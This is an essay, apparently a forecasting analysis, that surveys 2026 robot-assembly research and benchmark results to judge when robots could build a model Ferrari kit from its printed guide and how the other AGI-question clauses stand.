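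So a robot that knew the exact shape and destination of every part, and picked them up from a custom tray, still usually needed help to assemble objects with nine parts or fewer. Small parts slipped between the gripper's fingers, and little errors in position built up until the last parts no longer fitted. Fabrica also handles only insertions. It can't drive screws, turn the half-built object over or move a part again after placing it. Other researchers train robots on demonstrations instead of a manual, as in *FurnitureVLA* (2026), which covers full-size furniture.

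*AssemblyBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, has manuals but no robot. The researchers made manuals for 2,789 objects, many of them industrial, with 2 to 20 parts each and 6.7 on average. They rendered the diagrams from computer models and had GPT-4.1 write the text. Their AI system takes a manual and a 3D scan of each part, and predicts which part each step refers to, the path that part should take as a sequence of 12 poses, and where it ends up.

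The system put the parts in the right final positions for 34.6% of the test objects. When its predicted movements were run in a physics simulator, where parts can collide and jam, only 13.6% of the objects came out right. Telling the system the correct order raised this to 33.6%. The simulator ignored gravity and didn't require a gripper to fit between the parts, so a real robot would probably do worse.

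Li and colleagues also ran a version that used only the diagrams. It did about as well as the full one (35.0% against 34.6% on final positions), so the Ferrari guides' short written instructions may not help a robot much either. The text would matter more where it gives information missing from the photographs, such as the type of screw.

### Noticing and fixing mistakes

Of these systems, BrickCraft checks its work most explicitly. After each placement, it compares the outline of the structure in the camera image with the outline it expected, and moves on if the two overlap enough. The same comparison lets it pick up where it left off after an interruption. But it can't yet repair a failed step, for example by gripping the brick again or straightening a bent structure.

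*JARVIS* (2026), a benchmark from October, tests whether a general AI model can do this by looking at the table and deciding what to do next, using LEGO in a simulator. The model gets the pages of a picture-only manual and a view of a partly built structure, then writes a program to control the arm, using ready-made functions for grasping and placing. Each of the 50 tasks requires adding between 1 and 29 bricks. Scores run from 0 to 100 with partial credit, and a brick up to 5 cm from its target can count as placed.

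The best of nine models, DeepSeek-V4.1, scored 17.4. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 scored between 15 and 17, but all three are about a year old and have much stronger successors. All of them scored lower when they had to add more bricks. With 30 to 78 bricks already in place, the three models in the detailed comparison averaged 30 points for adding one or two bricks, 17 for three to five and 11 for six or more.

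Reading the manual was a large part of the trouble, since the best model picked out only 25% of the required steps. Even when the researchers supplied the correct brick and target, the best model averaged just 24 points per placement. Arms and held bricks often knocked into the structure and scattered it.

Letting the models look at the result and revise their work didn't reliably help either. After one round of revision, Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.8, compared with 17.1 when it wrote the whole program in advance. On 25 tasks that tested recovery from errors, the average score rose by less than half a point. Newer models may well be better at this, but these results are a bad sign for the Ferrari task, where a robot has to catch most of its own errors to finish.

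### How much of the Ferrari build do these systems cover?

| Job | Manual2Skill | Manual2Skill++ | BrickCraft | AssemblyBench | Fabrica |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a manual | Yes, with pages cropped by hand | Yes, including connectors | No, uses a digital design | Yes, computer-made manuals | No, uses exact models |
| Finding the parts | Yes, mostly six or fewer | Yes, from 3D models | Sorted in advance | Yes, from 3D scans | Custom tray |
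| Working out the order | From the manual | From the manual | By virtual disassembly | From the manual | By virtual disassembly |
| Working out the pose | Estimated from the drawing | Calculated from paired holes | Highlighted in the camera image | Predicted, with the path | Known from the models |
| Moving real parts | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Joining them | People do it | Simulated, including screws | Real Duplo bricks | Simulated, no fastening | Real insertions only |
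| Checking the result | Pose check before the final approach | Force sensing during insertion | Outline after every brick | No | Detects success, up to three tries |

Each job has at least one system that does it to some extent, but no system does them all. Combining the systems would not be easy, because BrickCraft and Fabrica get much of their reliability from exact designs and orderly parts, which a robot working from a box of parts and a printed guide wouldn't have.

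Even a perfect combination of these systems couldn't build much of the kit. None of them drives real screws, let alone 3 mm ones, or tells screws apart by their threads. They work only with rigid parts, so they can't route a spark plug lead or a fuel line. They don't apply glue or decals. The largest object has nine parts in Fabrica and 20 in AssemblyBench, compared with about 450 in the Ferrari. None of the systems has had to keep track of half-finished pieces over 112 stages.

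Manual2Skill and CAPER both read manuals for products they had not been specially trained on, and got a useful share of the steps right. But neither has gone from an unedited manual to a finished real object without help. Manual2Skill needed cropped pages, scanned parts and people to do the insertions, and CAPER's robot worked only in simulation.

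## How dexterous and reliable are robots in late 2026?

Robots became much better at assembly during 2026, mostly with objects they had practised on. The manual-reading systems split the work among separate programs, but most leading robotics laboratories now use one large model that processes images from the robot's cameras and controls its arms directly.

### Foundation models and transfer

Developers first train a robot foundation model on broad data, such as video, text and recordings of many robots, and then fine-tune it, which means adapting it to a particular robot and task. One common kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), takes camera images and a short instruction, such as "insert the wheel", and repeatedly outputs the next few arm movements until the task is finished. To fine-tune a VLA, people usually steer the robot through the task many times by remote control, and the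 developers train the model to copy the recordings.

In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that every leading company working on the hardest robot tasks starts from a pretrained model. They cite a Toyota Research Institute comparison, with about 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials, in which the pretrained model matched or beat models built for a single task on nearly all the tasks.

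The hard part is transfer, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. Rivière and Denain call it the main bottleneck and advise, of robot demonstrations, that "unless transfer is explicitly shown, it should not be assumed." For example, a video of a robot turning a key usually shows only that the robot can turn that key in that lock.

Transfer is hard partly because precise work leaves little room for error. A robot can be 10 cm off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Small errors also compound. If an arm drifts slightly from the movements in its training recordings, its cameras capture a scene the recordings never covered, and its next movement is likely to be worse. With an unfamiliar object, the scene is outside the recordings from the start.

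### Epoch AI's grades in February 2026

Rivière and Denain sorted 14 tasks into five grades of maturity:

| Grade | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have done only fragments of the task | IKEA furniture, simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills work, under severe constraints | Cables inside a PC case, inserting small objects |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills are reasonably reliable in controlled settings | Folding basic laundry, sorting packages |
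| Pilot deployment | Real use, limited in area or scope | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven value | Picking items in a warehouse |

The tasks most like the Ferrari kit were in the bottom two grades. The furniture task required a robot to build something comparable to an IKEA dressing table, without having trained on that model, in at most four times the time a person needs. In the closest attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place while a person put in the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank needed special handles.

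Nobody had tried the PC task, in which the robot had to connect at least three kinds of cable inside a case and the computer then had to start. Robots had done well with easier connections, though. One system inserted four types of rigid connector with 100% success, taking 27 seconds for each. The battery maker CATL had humanoid robots plugging connectors into battery packs at human speed, with 99% reliability. Those connectors were on flexible cables, so CATL's result is one of the more encouraging for the Ferrari's spark plug leads.

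The third task was to insert a small object, such as a key or a card, into its slot, using a different example of the object from the ones in training. Robots from several companies had done parts of this:

| Robot maker | Task | Speed compared with a person |
|---|---|---|
| Skild AI | Put earphones into their charging case | At least 3 times slower |
| Google DeepMind | Lace a shoe | About 4 times slower |
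| Physical Intelligence | Turn a key in a lockbox and a door | About 5 times slower |
| ByteDance | Push a lace through eyelets, 83% success | About 5 times slower |

None of them had shown that the skill carried over to other objects. The key was one of the tasks in the "Robot Olympics", a challenge meant to be beyond the robots of the time. Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up, averaged about 52% success across its Olympic tasks, after collecting less than nine hours of data for most of them.

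The challenge's creator was still surprised by how well the robots did. He had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to need a sense of force, he explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Physical Intelligence's robots had only cameras and learned from hundreds of demonstrations per task. BrickCraft's robot did much worse at joining Duplo bricks without its force sensor, so whether a robot needs force sensing probably depends on how much practice it gets and how visible the contact is. For example, it is hard to see on camera whether a screw is tight.

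The clause sets no time limit, so these robots' speed matters much less than their reliability. A robot that took five times a person's estimated building time and never stopped would finish the kit in 5 to 12 days.

### A real chair, held together by magnets

*FurnitureVLA*, a paper on full-size furniture, came out in July, five months after Epoch's report. A team at Mitsubishi Electric's research laboratories and two universities fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 VLA to control two arms. They used IKEA's Lack side table, Kallax shelf and Ivar chair.

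Each product needs four to seven subtasks, such as inserting a rail or lifting the half-built frame upright. The longest build takes 155 seconds, or 1,550 control steps at ten steps per second. The team trained the model on one subtask at a time and added an output that rises from 0 to 1 as the subtask progresses. When this output stays high, the software moves on to the next subtask.

In simulation, with 500 demonstrations of each product, the robot completed 98% of the tables, 85% of the shelves and 56% of the chairs. The same VLA without the subtasks and progress number completed 91%, 11% and 41%. The study's plainest test of transfer was to run the pretrained model without any fine-tuning on these products, and it never built one.

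The team then had real arms build the chair, after 100 demonstrations by remote control. The robot finished it in 6 of 15 attempts (40%). Magnets in the screw holes replaced the screws and let parts snap together even when they were 1 cm out of line, though at 1.5 cm they fell apart. The Ferrari's tolerances are far tighter. Each part also started within 3 cm and 5° of a fixed position.

The team also tested each of the chair's seven subtasks alone, starting from a correct half-built chair, and success rates ranged from 67% to 87%. If failures were independent, multiplying those rates would give a 17% chance of a complete chair, but the robot achieved 40%. With 15 attempts, luck may explain some of the difference, but the result also fits the idea that failures cluster, so that a run that begins well tends to continue well. Long builds may therefore succeed somewhat more often than the earlier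 calculation with independent errors suggests.

Does this change Epoch's grade for furniture? Not by itself, since the robot had trained on the chair it built and skipped the fastening.

### A toy car and a power drill

The task most similar to the Ferrari test so far is assembling a toy called the Pup Go Car, which two robot arms did in *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026). Jim Fan, NVIDIA's head of robotics research, helped supervise the project. The project page shows full builds at normal speed.

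The measured task covers only part of the car's assembly, with two parts and two screws. The robot puts the yellow roof on the body and tightens its screw with a power drill, passes the drill to the other hand, turns the car over, inserts one wheel and tightens its screw. The average recording lasts two minutes, but the video on the project page is labeled five minutes, so it may show more of the assembly than the trials measured.

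The model trained on eight hours of recordings of the robot working on this toy, equivalent to about 240 two-minute builds, and on 100 more runs in which a person took over when the robot made a mistake. The robot used no printed instructions because it learned the order of the steps from the demonstrations. It completed the task in 9 of 20 attempts and averaged 89% with partial credit.

That is a modest success rate for two parts, but the robot used a real tool on real screws. When Rivière and Denain gave furniture assembly their lowest grade, they listed tool use among the unproven core skills. Given the drill and chair results, "significant limits in lab" would now be a fair grade for assembly, although neither robot built anything it hadn't trained on.

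Jiang and colleagues focused mainly on memory. Most robot foundation models see only the current camera images, or a few recent ones, which is a problem in assembly because different stages can look alike. A half-tightened screw looks much like a tight one, so a robot without memory may skip a step or repeat it. FurnitureVLA had the same problem and needed its progress number to rise smoothly. When the team gave each subtask one fixed number instead, the robot got stuck and never finished a product.

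RoboTTT stores the past in a small neural network inside the main one. This inner network keeps learning while the robot works. At each moment *t*, the system computes two summaries of what the robot is seeing and doing, *K* and *V*, and adjusts the inner network's weights *W* so that it gets better at producing *V* from *K*:

*W*(*t*) = *W*(*t*−1) − η · gradient of |*f*(*K*) − *V*|²

Here *f* is the inner network and η sets the size of the adjustment. The weights then hold a compressed record of the whole episode. They stay the same size, so the robot doesn't slow down as the episode gets longer.

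The group pretrained RoboTTT on sequences of up to 8,000 timesteps, or a little over four minutes. Lengthening the sequences from 1,000 to 8,000 timesteps raised the average score on three assembly tasks from 43.9% to 71.5%. On the toy car, the version without memory finished 3 of 20 attempts. Memory also helped the robot notice failures. When the drill missed the roof screw, RoboTTT lifted the arm, realigned it and retried, while the other models continued as if the screw were tight. In another test, a person pulled off a part that the robot had already installed. The robot reinstalled the roof in 15 of 20 attempts and a wheel in 18 of 20.

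A Ferrari build still takes several hundred times longer than four minutes. That may not matter much, because the guides divide the work into numbered stages. A language model could keep a written list of the finished stages, so the robot's own memory would only have to cover the current one.

The other two tasks test length and transfer. In one, the robot builds a toy called the "Gear Bot" by fitting two gears, four wheels and a head onto a chassis. It has to turn the chassis over twice and then drive the finished toy with its remote control. The whole task takes about five minutes. Trained on five hours of data, RoboTTT succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, and the alternatives never did.

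To test transfer, the group used an electrical circuit kit whose components can be combined in about 80 ways. They trained the model on 20 of these combinations and tested it on the others. It built the new circuits in 13 of 20 attempts from a written description, and in 6 of 10 from only a single video of a person building the circuit. So the robot could rearrange familiar pieces by following a description or video, which falls short of assembling a kit of unfamiliar pieces.

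### Twenty kinds of joint, in simulation

In *AlphaNIST*, Zhang, Akinola and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot by trial and error, without human demonstrations. Demonstrations are slow to collect, and people can't easily demonstrate a good way to turn a 4 mm nut with a robot's two-fingered gripper. The robot learned on a standard test board from NIST, the US standards institute, which has 20 joints, including pegs, gears, electrical plugs, and nuts that go onto bolts.

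The robot received a reward only when a part was within 1 mm of its final position, with nothing for getting close. Rewards this rare normally make learning very slow, because a beginner almost never earns one. The group got round this by starting many attempts partway through, with the part already in the gripper or half inserted. They also concentrated practice where it was most useful. If the robot currently succeeds from a given starting point with probability *p*, the chance of picking that starting point is proportional to:

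ε + √(*p*(1 − *p*))

The square root is largest at *p* = 0.5, so the robot practises most on situations it can handle about half the time. The small constant ε means the robot still practises every situation sometimes.

One network learned all 20 joints and succeeded in 98.2% of training attempts. Separate networks with the same amount of practice per network averaged 81.4% and almost never managed three of the smallest parts. Learning all the joints together apparently helped with the hardest parts. The robot also found methods nobody had taught it. The *AlphaNIST* project page shows it tapping one side of a small nut to turn it along the bolt, and putting a peg down to grip it again nearer the end.

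Zhang and colleagues also trained the robot to fit several parts in one run, in any order, with a reward only when all of them were in place:

| Parts in one run | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 99% | 97% | 93% | 90% | 87% | 84% |

The decline is steady. An 84% success rate with ten parts is about 98.3% per part. If that rate held for all 450 parts of the Ferrari, the robot would complete roughly one car in 2,500 attempts. This estimate is crude, but it gives a sense of how much more reliable the robot would need to be.

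All of these results come from simulation, where the robot received the exact shape and position of each part. A real robot would have to work from imperfect camera images, and the group has not yet tried the physical board. The robot also trained and tested on the same 20 joints, so the results don't measure how it would do with new parts. The smallest parts are 4 mm across, compared with 1.7 mm for the Ferrari's smallest screws.

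### The November models

Two of the largest laboratories in the field released new models within a day of each other in November 2026. NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2 at the Conference on Robot Learning in Austin. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) notes that attention there was moving from robots that walk to robots that handle things such as gears, cables and small components.

GR00T 2 predicts both the robot's next movements and what its cameras will see as a result. Because it predicts images, it can learn from ordinary video, which shows what happens when a hand pushes a part into a slot but contains no record of motor commands. According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, NVIDIA pretrained GR00T 2 on about 403,000 hours of first-person video of people. It also used 10,000 hours of people working with a hand-held gripper and 23,500 hours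 of robots under remote control. As the amount of human video increased, average progress on 72 real-robot tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

This approach also produced the strongest evidence of transfer so far. On 50 tasks that the robot had never performed, GR00T 2 succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% of the time after five demonstrations of each task (less than three minutes of data). Nine months earlier, Epoch's report had described fine-tuning with hours of data per task.

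GR00T 2 can also learn a task from demonstrations recorded without the robot. One robot, trained on the task only with recordings of people, laid and wetted the filter paper in a laboratory funnel in 65% of attempts. Another pair of arms, trained on demonstrations with the hand-held gripper, built a toy truck in 60% of attempts. The robot still needs some general training with its own arms first.

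The most impressive reliability figure is for repeated assembly. Robots tried to build three kinds of toy 100 times each and succeeded 97 or 98 times with each kind. A larger reasoning model planned and checked the work, while GR00T 2 moved the arms and recovered from errors. The robots had presumably trained on those toys. In July, RoboTTT, which was built on an earlier GR00T model, finished its toy car less than half the time. The toys differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the gain looks large.

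If each of the Ferrari's 112 stages were as reliable as one of these toys, at 97.5%, the chance of completing all 112 without a failure would be about 6%, and a company would need around 17 kits on average to complete one. A laboratory could easily afford that. At 95%, GR00T 2's success rate after five demonstrations, the chance falls to 0.3%, and the company would need about 300 kits. Both estimates assume that a Ferrari stage is no harder than a toy or a short task, which is optimistic for the stages with tubing and tiny screws.

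Splitting the planner from the model that moves the arms still saves a lot of time. According to 易, the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra can control robots directly and scored 74.8% on a robotics benchmark, but it takes 18.56 seconds to decide each move. A fast version of GR00T 2 takes about an eighth of a second.

Parada (2026) presents Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety. It pairs a VLA with a reasoning model that plans. The product page describes robots that screw in light bulbs and tie knots, and a VLA that developers can adapt to any two-armed robot in a few hours. The robots can explain what they are doing as they work, which is close to the reporting ability that Barnett asks for.

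The clearest figure for version 2.5 is from *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Blanco, 2026), which reports a 96% success rate for Apollo 2 humanoids collecting the parts for a job and sorting mixed metal brackets on a Mercedes-Benz production line. These tasks are similar to what a robot would have to do first with an open Ferrari kit, before assembling anything. However, metal brackets are probably much easier to tell apart than screws that differ only in their threads.

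The previous version, Gemini Robotics 2, gives a better idea of how well robots do fine work. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), which announced it in July, emphasized control of a humanoid's whole body. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* cites two of DeepMind's results. Two arms with simple two-fingered grippers succeeded in 89.6% of precise insertions, while a human-like hand succeeded only 40% of the time with a ziplock bag. The tasks differ, but DeepMind also wrote that multi-finger work "remains challenging". For the Ferrari, the simple gripper is probably the better choice for now.

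### How much of this carries over to the Ferrari

Robots have shown some ability to apply their skills to new tasks and settings in the real world. GR00T 2 completed 40% of its new tasks without demonstrations, RoboTTT built new arrangements of familiar circuit parts, and Rivière and Denain report that a Physical Intelligence model folded 50 unfamiliar items in a new home. However, folding tolerates small errors, since a slightly crooked shirt still counts as folded.

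For most of what the kit demands, the evidence is narrower:

| What the kit demands | Nearest result | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving screws | Two screws with a power drill, on a toy car | Trained object only |
| Fitting a set of parts into a whole | Three toys, 97 or 98 successes in 100 | Presumably trained objects only |
| Threading thin, flexible lines | Shoelaces through eyelets, 83% | Trained object only |
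| Working with parts of about 4 mm | 20 joints on a test board | Simulation only |
| Completing hundreds of parts in one build | Ten parts, 84% | Not shown, even in simulation |
| Building an unfamiliar kit from its printed guide | Circuits from a description or a video | Not shown |

On the loose reading of the clause, the missing transfer hardly matters, because a company could train a robot on the Ferrari itself. RoboTTT's eight hours of recordings were about 240 times the length of its two-minute task. At that ratio, a build of 23 to 58 hours would need about 5,500 to 14,000 hours of demonstrations. That is a lot for a hobby kit, but less than the 23,500 hours of remote-controlled robot work that NVIDIA used for GR00T 2. Five demonstrations of the whole build would take only 115 to 290 hours. These are low estimates, because people work more slowly by remote control than by hand, and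 RoboTTT still failed more than half the time.

A company with enough money and interest might therefore get a robot through most of the kit by practice alone. On the strict reading, the robot would also have to handle a kit it had never practised. Figures for that range from GR00T 2's 40% to the zero that π0.5 scored on three pieces of IKEA furniture, with magnets in place of the screws.

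## Which of the other clauses are still unmet?

The robotics requirement can account for the gap only if AI systems would meet the other clauses before the robotics one. If no system passed the two-hour Turing test until 2035, for example, meeting the model car requirement years earlier wouldn't change the strong question's date. The two questions have seven other clauses besides the model car, three in the strong question and four in the weak one.

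A system can have the ability a clause describes before anyone has run the test that Aguirre or Barnett described. So a clause can be passed, or probably passable but never formally run, or not yet passable on the evidence so far. The clauses stood like this in December 2026:

| Question | Clause | Threshold | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test | Good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize | Probably passable, never run in that form |
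| Weak | Winogrande | 90% | Probably passable, but leading developers rarely publish scores |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | 75th percentile | Passed |
| Weak | *Montezuma's Revenge* | All 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play | Not yet passable on the evidence so far |
| Strong | Turing test | Two hours, with judges trying to unmask the machine | Never run, and the ability is in doubt |
| Strong | MMLU | 90% average | Passed |
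| Strong | APPS | 90% of interview problems at the first attempt | Probably passable, apparently never run on a leading 2026 model |

### The weak question's exams

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, said that GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, GPT-3 the pronoun test and GPT-4 the SAT, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). By his count, the Atari game was the only one of the weak question's four tests still unmet.

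The claim that the SAT clause has been met is sound. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 in mathematics, at about the 89th percentile. The 75th percentile in 2016 was about 600. OpenAI typed in the questions and added pictures only where needed, whereas Aguirre wanted the system to work from images of the pages. Current models read such pages easily, so few people would object to this difference.

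The pronoun claim is weaker. In 2020, GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas, a set of fewer than 300 questions. Aguirre asked for a more robust version and gave Winogrande as his example. GPT-3 scored only about 78% on that test, and GPT-4 scored 87.5% on it in 2023. Today's models would very probably clear 90%, but the test is no longer widely used and developers have little reason to run it.

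Mollick's three passes also came from three different models, but the weak question requires a single unified system. A current model could presumably repeat all three results, though someone would have to demonstrate this or its developer would have to credibly state it.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The Atari game has been the main obstacle for years. On the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025*, one trader bet against because of the game and the unified-system rule. Another wrote that every task except the Turing test and unification had been met, and someone replied that nobody had solved the game "to this degree". whybyfire's *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, which tested OpenAI's computer-using agent on games, describes the weak question as "resolved in spirit" since 2020 and still open because of this one clause.

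The first level of the game is a pyramid of 24 rooms, and a player can finish it without exploring them all. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) explains that the player needs three of the four keys to finish the level, and must save two of them until the third-to-last room. That takes visits to at least 15 rooms. A system could complete the level and score well with nine rooms unseen, so a high score doesn't show that the clause has been met.

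The best recent evidence on all 24 rooms comes from *TopoExplore* (2026), which compares two algorithms built for exploration. The older one, Go-Explore, records the places it has reached, returns to one and explores from there. TopoExplore adds a preference for unvisited rooms surrounded by visited ones. In 50 paired runs, Go-Explore reached the last room 62% of the time and TopoExplore 60%. The successful runs took a median of 42 million frames for Go-Explore and 43 million for TopoExplore.

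The game runs at 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames (100 × 3,600 × 60). The algorithms needed nearly 200 hours, about twice the limit, and often still failed. TopoExplore started faster, finding its fifth room after the equivalent of 3.2 hours, compared with 4.6 for Go-Explore, but its lead had faded by two million frames, or about nine hours.

Such runs also might not count, because the original Go-Explore returns to an earlier place by reloading a saved game, which goes beyond the "standard controls" in the clause. Neither algorithm can take the SAT, so both would fail the unified-system rule anyway.

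A general model might do better, because it already knows what keys, ladders and skulls are and has probably read descriptions of the game. The clause limits hours of play but doesn't mention reading. The nearest evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7%, a state-of-the-art result. That is some evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar game, but *Montezuma's Revenge* also needs well-timed jumps, and mistiming one kills the character.

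Slow thinking need not disqualify a model, since the clause counts the equivalent of real-time play and the emulator can pause between moves, but it would make the attempt much longer. GPT-6 Astra took about 18.6 seconds to choose each move on the robotics benchmark described earlier. At that speed, with four decisions per second of game time, an hour of play would take about three days.

Apparently nobody has published a serious attempt at all 24 rooms with a leading 2026 model. Forecasters had expected faster progress. On Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), 61 people gave a median date of January 2026 for an AI learning the game in under half an hour. The weak question permits 200 times as much play, and the exploration algorithms of July 2026 couldn't meet even that limit.

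### MMLU and APPS

The MMLU clause has the clearest status of the strong question's three cognitive clauses. OpenAI reported 92.3% for its o1 model in September 2024, and several later models have passed 90%. Barnett's clause refers to the mean across all the tasks, which suggests weighting the 57 subjects equally, but developers often average over all the questions instead. Equal weights would probably raise the score, because professional law makes up about a tenth of the questions and models do relatively badly on it.

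Alvin Ånestrand reviewed the questions clause by clause in 2025, quoting a version that still required at least 75% in every subject. Metaculus has since dropped that requirement. Even a very strong model could have failed it, because the official answers in some subjects, above all virology, contain many mistakes.

APPS is odder. The published scores look far from 90%, but they come from weak or old models:

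| Source | Model | Interview problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Is More Than Text* | Five open models | 16% to 31.5% |
| *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform* | GPT-4o alone | 43.5% |
| *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform* | GPT-4o, several agents working together | 77.5% |

*Code Is More Than Text* (2026) tested five small or ageing models, the best of which was Qwen3-Coder-30B. These models passed 80% to 95% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, so APPS is a much harder test.

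In *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, did far better when software had several copies of it cooperate. The 77.5% is the highest score recorded here on APPS interview problems, but the sample was probably small, because the three comparison figures, 43.5%, 52.2% and 65.2%, match 20, 24 and 30 successes out of 46. The APPS test set has 3,000 interview problems.

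*ARIADNE* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also used GPT-4o, and had it choose a strategy, write a program, invent tests for it and repair it before submitting. This system scored 41.3% on APPS. On 13 problems from a regional university competition, it solved three with one submission per problem and seven with five, which illustrates how much the "first attempt only" rule matters.

Current leading models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but their developers don't seem to have published APPS scores. The closest indirect evidence is OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, from February 2025. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives results for o3 on a contest from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, with 1,162 attempts at each problem:

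| Problem's difficulty rating | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 800 | 99% |
| 1200 | 92% |
| 1400 | 93% |
| 1900 | 95% |
| 2400 | 60% |
| 2200 | 5% |

APPS draws heavily on the same site and on the interview-practice site LeetCode, according to *Proving the Coding Interview* (2025). The interview problems in APPS probably resemble those in the first four rows more than those in the last two. If so, o3 was close to 90% nearly two years ago, and today's models should be above that.

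The main risk is that the benchmark may fail correct programs. Each problem comes with a few pairs of inputs and expected outputs, and a program passes only if it reproduces every output. A correct program can therefore fail when a problem has several right answers or an expected output is wrong. If this happened on more than one in ten of the interview problems, even a perfect programmer would miss the threshold. Nobody will know until someone runs the test, which would take a laboratory perhaps an afternoon.

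### The two Turing tests

The weak question's version is a text conversation of the kind the Loebner contest held. The contest has been defunct since about 2020, so no program can now win the medal, and a judgement that a system *would* win has to rest on a similar test.

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) comes closest to meeting the Turing test clause. Each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Students and paid online participants were tested separately. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when its instructions told it to adopt a particular human persona, and 36% of the time when they didn't.

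In both questions, an AI assistant can fail the Turing test for reasons that have little to do with its ability. Developers train their assistants to say that they are AI systems and to refuse dangerous requests. If a judge asks for a nerve agent recipe, a person will say "no idea" or make a joke, while an assistant typically explains its policy. An assistant can also give itself away by knowing too much. The unified system has to score 90% across 57 academic subjects and then hide that knowledge in conversation.

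Barnett's two-hour adversarial version is much harder. A judge has time to return to something said an hour earlier or teach the other party a new game. Participants can also send audio files, so a judge can ask for a recording made in a noisy kitchen. Results from five-minute tests are little evidence of whether a system could handle these challenges. Barnett doesn't say what share of judges a system has to fool, and lets Metaculus's administrators decide whether a test was well designed.

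Apparently nobody has staged a test like this. On the prediction market *In what year will we have AGI*, one trader argues that a fair version would need extra software to disguise giveaways such as typing speed, and that nobody will ever run it. That prediction seems too pessimistic, because many people would enjoy organising one. But developers have an obvious reason to avoid it, since they would have to prepare a model to deceive people into thinking it is human for two hours and then publish how well it does.

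The adversarial Turing test is the only cognitive clause of the strong question that could plausibly take longer to meet than the robotics clause. The MMLU clause has been met, and the APPS clause probably only needs someone to run the benchmark.

### What the weak median measures

Resolving the weak question therefore depends partly on somebody staging a test. When a trader asked the creator of Manifold's weak AGI market what would happen if nobody tried the Loebner test, he said he would go by his own view and that of most industry experts. Metaculus is stricter because it requires a demonstration or a confident statement from the developers, who have little to gain from publicizing success with either a 1984 Atari game or a model car.

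Backdating the answer to when the abilities became public only partly helps, because if nobody tries a capable model on *Montezuma's Revenge* until 2028, there will be no earlier description to backdate it to.

A wait of this kind behaves differently from a wait for a technical advance. Suppose the ability already exists, and the chance that someone demonstrates it is the same in every month that passes without a demonstration. With a constant rate *h* per year, the median wait is:

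*T* = ln 2 / *h*

This formula doesn't depend on how long people have waited, so the median date gets later as time passes. A median two years away means *h* is about 0.35, or roughly a 29% chance of a demonstration in any one year. The weak median did stay about two years away from October 2025 to March 2026, but by mid-2026 it was only about 14 months away, so forecasters were not treating the clause purely as a matter of waiting for volunteers.

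This can widen or narrow the gap. If, for example, a system able to pass all four weak tests had existed since the start of 2026, the gap to the strong median of November 2030 would be almost five years, instead of the 3.2 years between the medians. A late date for weak AGI therefore makes the lag between cognitive and physical ability look shorter than it is.

The strong question has its own delays, which widen the gap instead. If a capable robot existed in 2029 and the two-hour Turing test took another year to arrange, that year would count towards the gap despite having nothing to do with robotics. The two delays partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be equal. The Atari run needs only one laboratory willing to spend the time, while the Turing test needs a developer willing to enter its model and many human participants. With 50 judges each spending two hours with one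 human participant and one machine, the test would take about 200 hours of human time.

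## Would more capable AI soon supply the missing robot skill?

AI systems have met, or are close to meeting, most of the strong question's cognitive clauses, but no robot has come near building the kit. How long robots lag behind depends on how much of their skill comes from intelligence. If a better model can work out how to move an arm, or can run the experiments that teach a robot to do it, manipulation should follow soon after the other abilities, and the robotics clause would delay the strong question's date only slightly. If manipulation has to wait for touch sensors, physical data or better hands, the clause could add years.

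### General models at the controls

Several groups tested the optimistic view in 2026 by connecting general AI models to robots. In *On Agentic Manipulation Policies*, Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues at Apple (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 control of an arm with a two-fingered gripper and three cameras. Their harness, the software that links the model to the robot, lets the model look through the cameras, run code and command movements, but has no ready-made routines for grasping or placing. The arm attempted 12 tasks, such as nesting cups or sorting tools into a bin, nine times each, and succeeded in 104 of the 108 attempts. Two leading models built specially for robot control succeeded 49 and 30 times.

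The group also ran different Claude models on 120 simulated tasks. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8% of attempts, the smaller Haiku 5.5 in 51.6%, and Opus 4.5, which is about a year old, in 35.2%. The simulated robot was the same each time and the models received no demonstrations, so for tasks like these, manipulation improved as a by-product of general progress.

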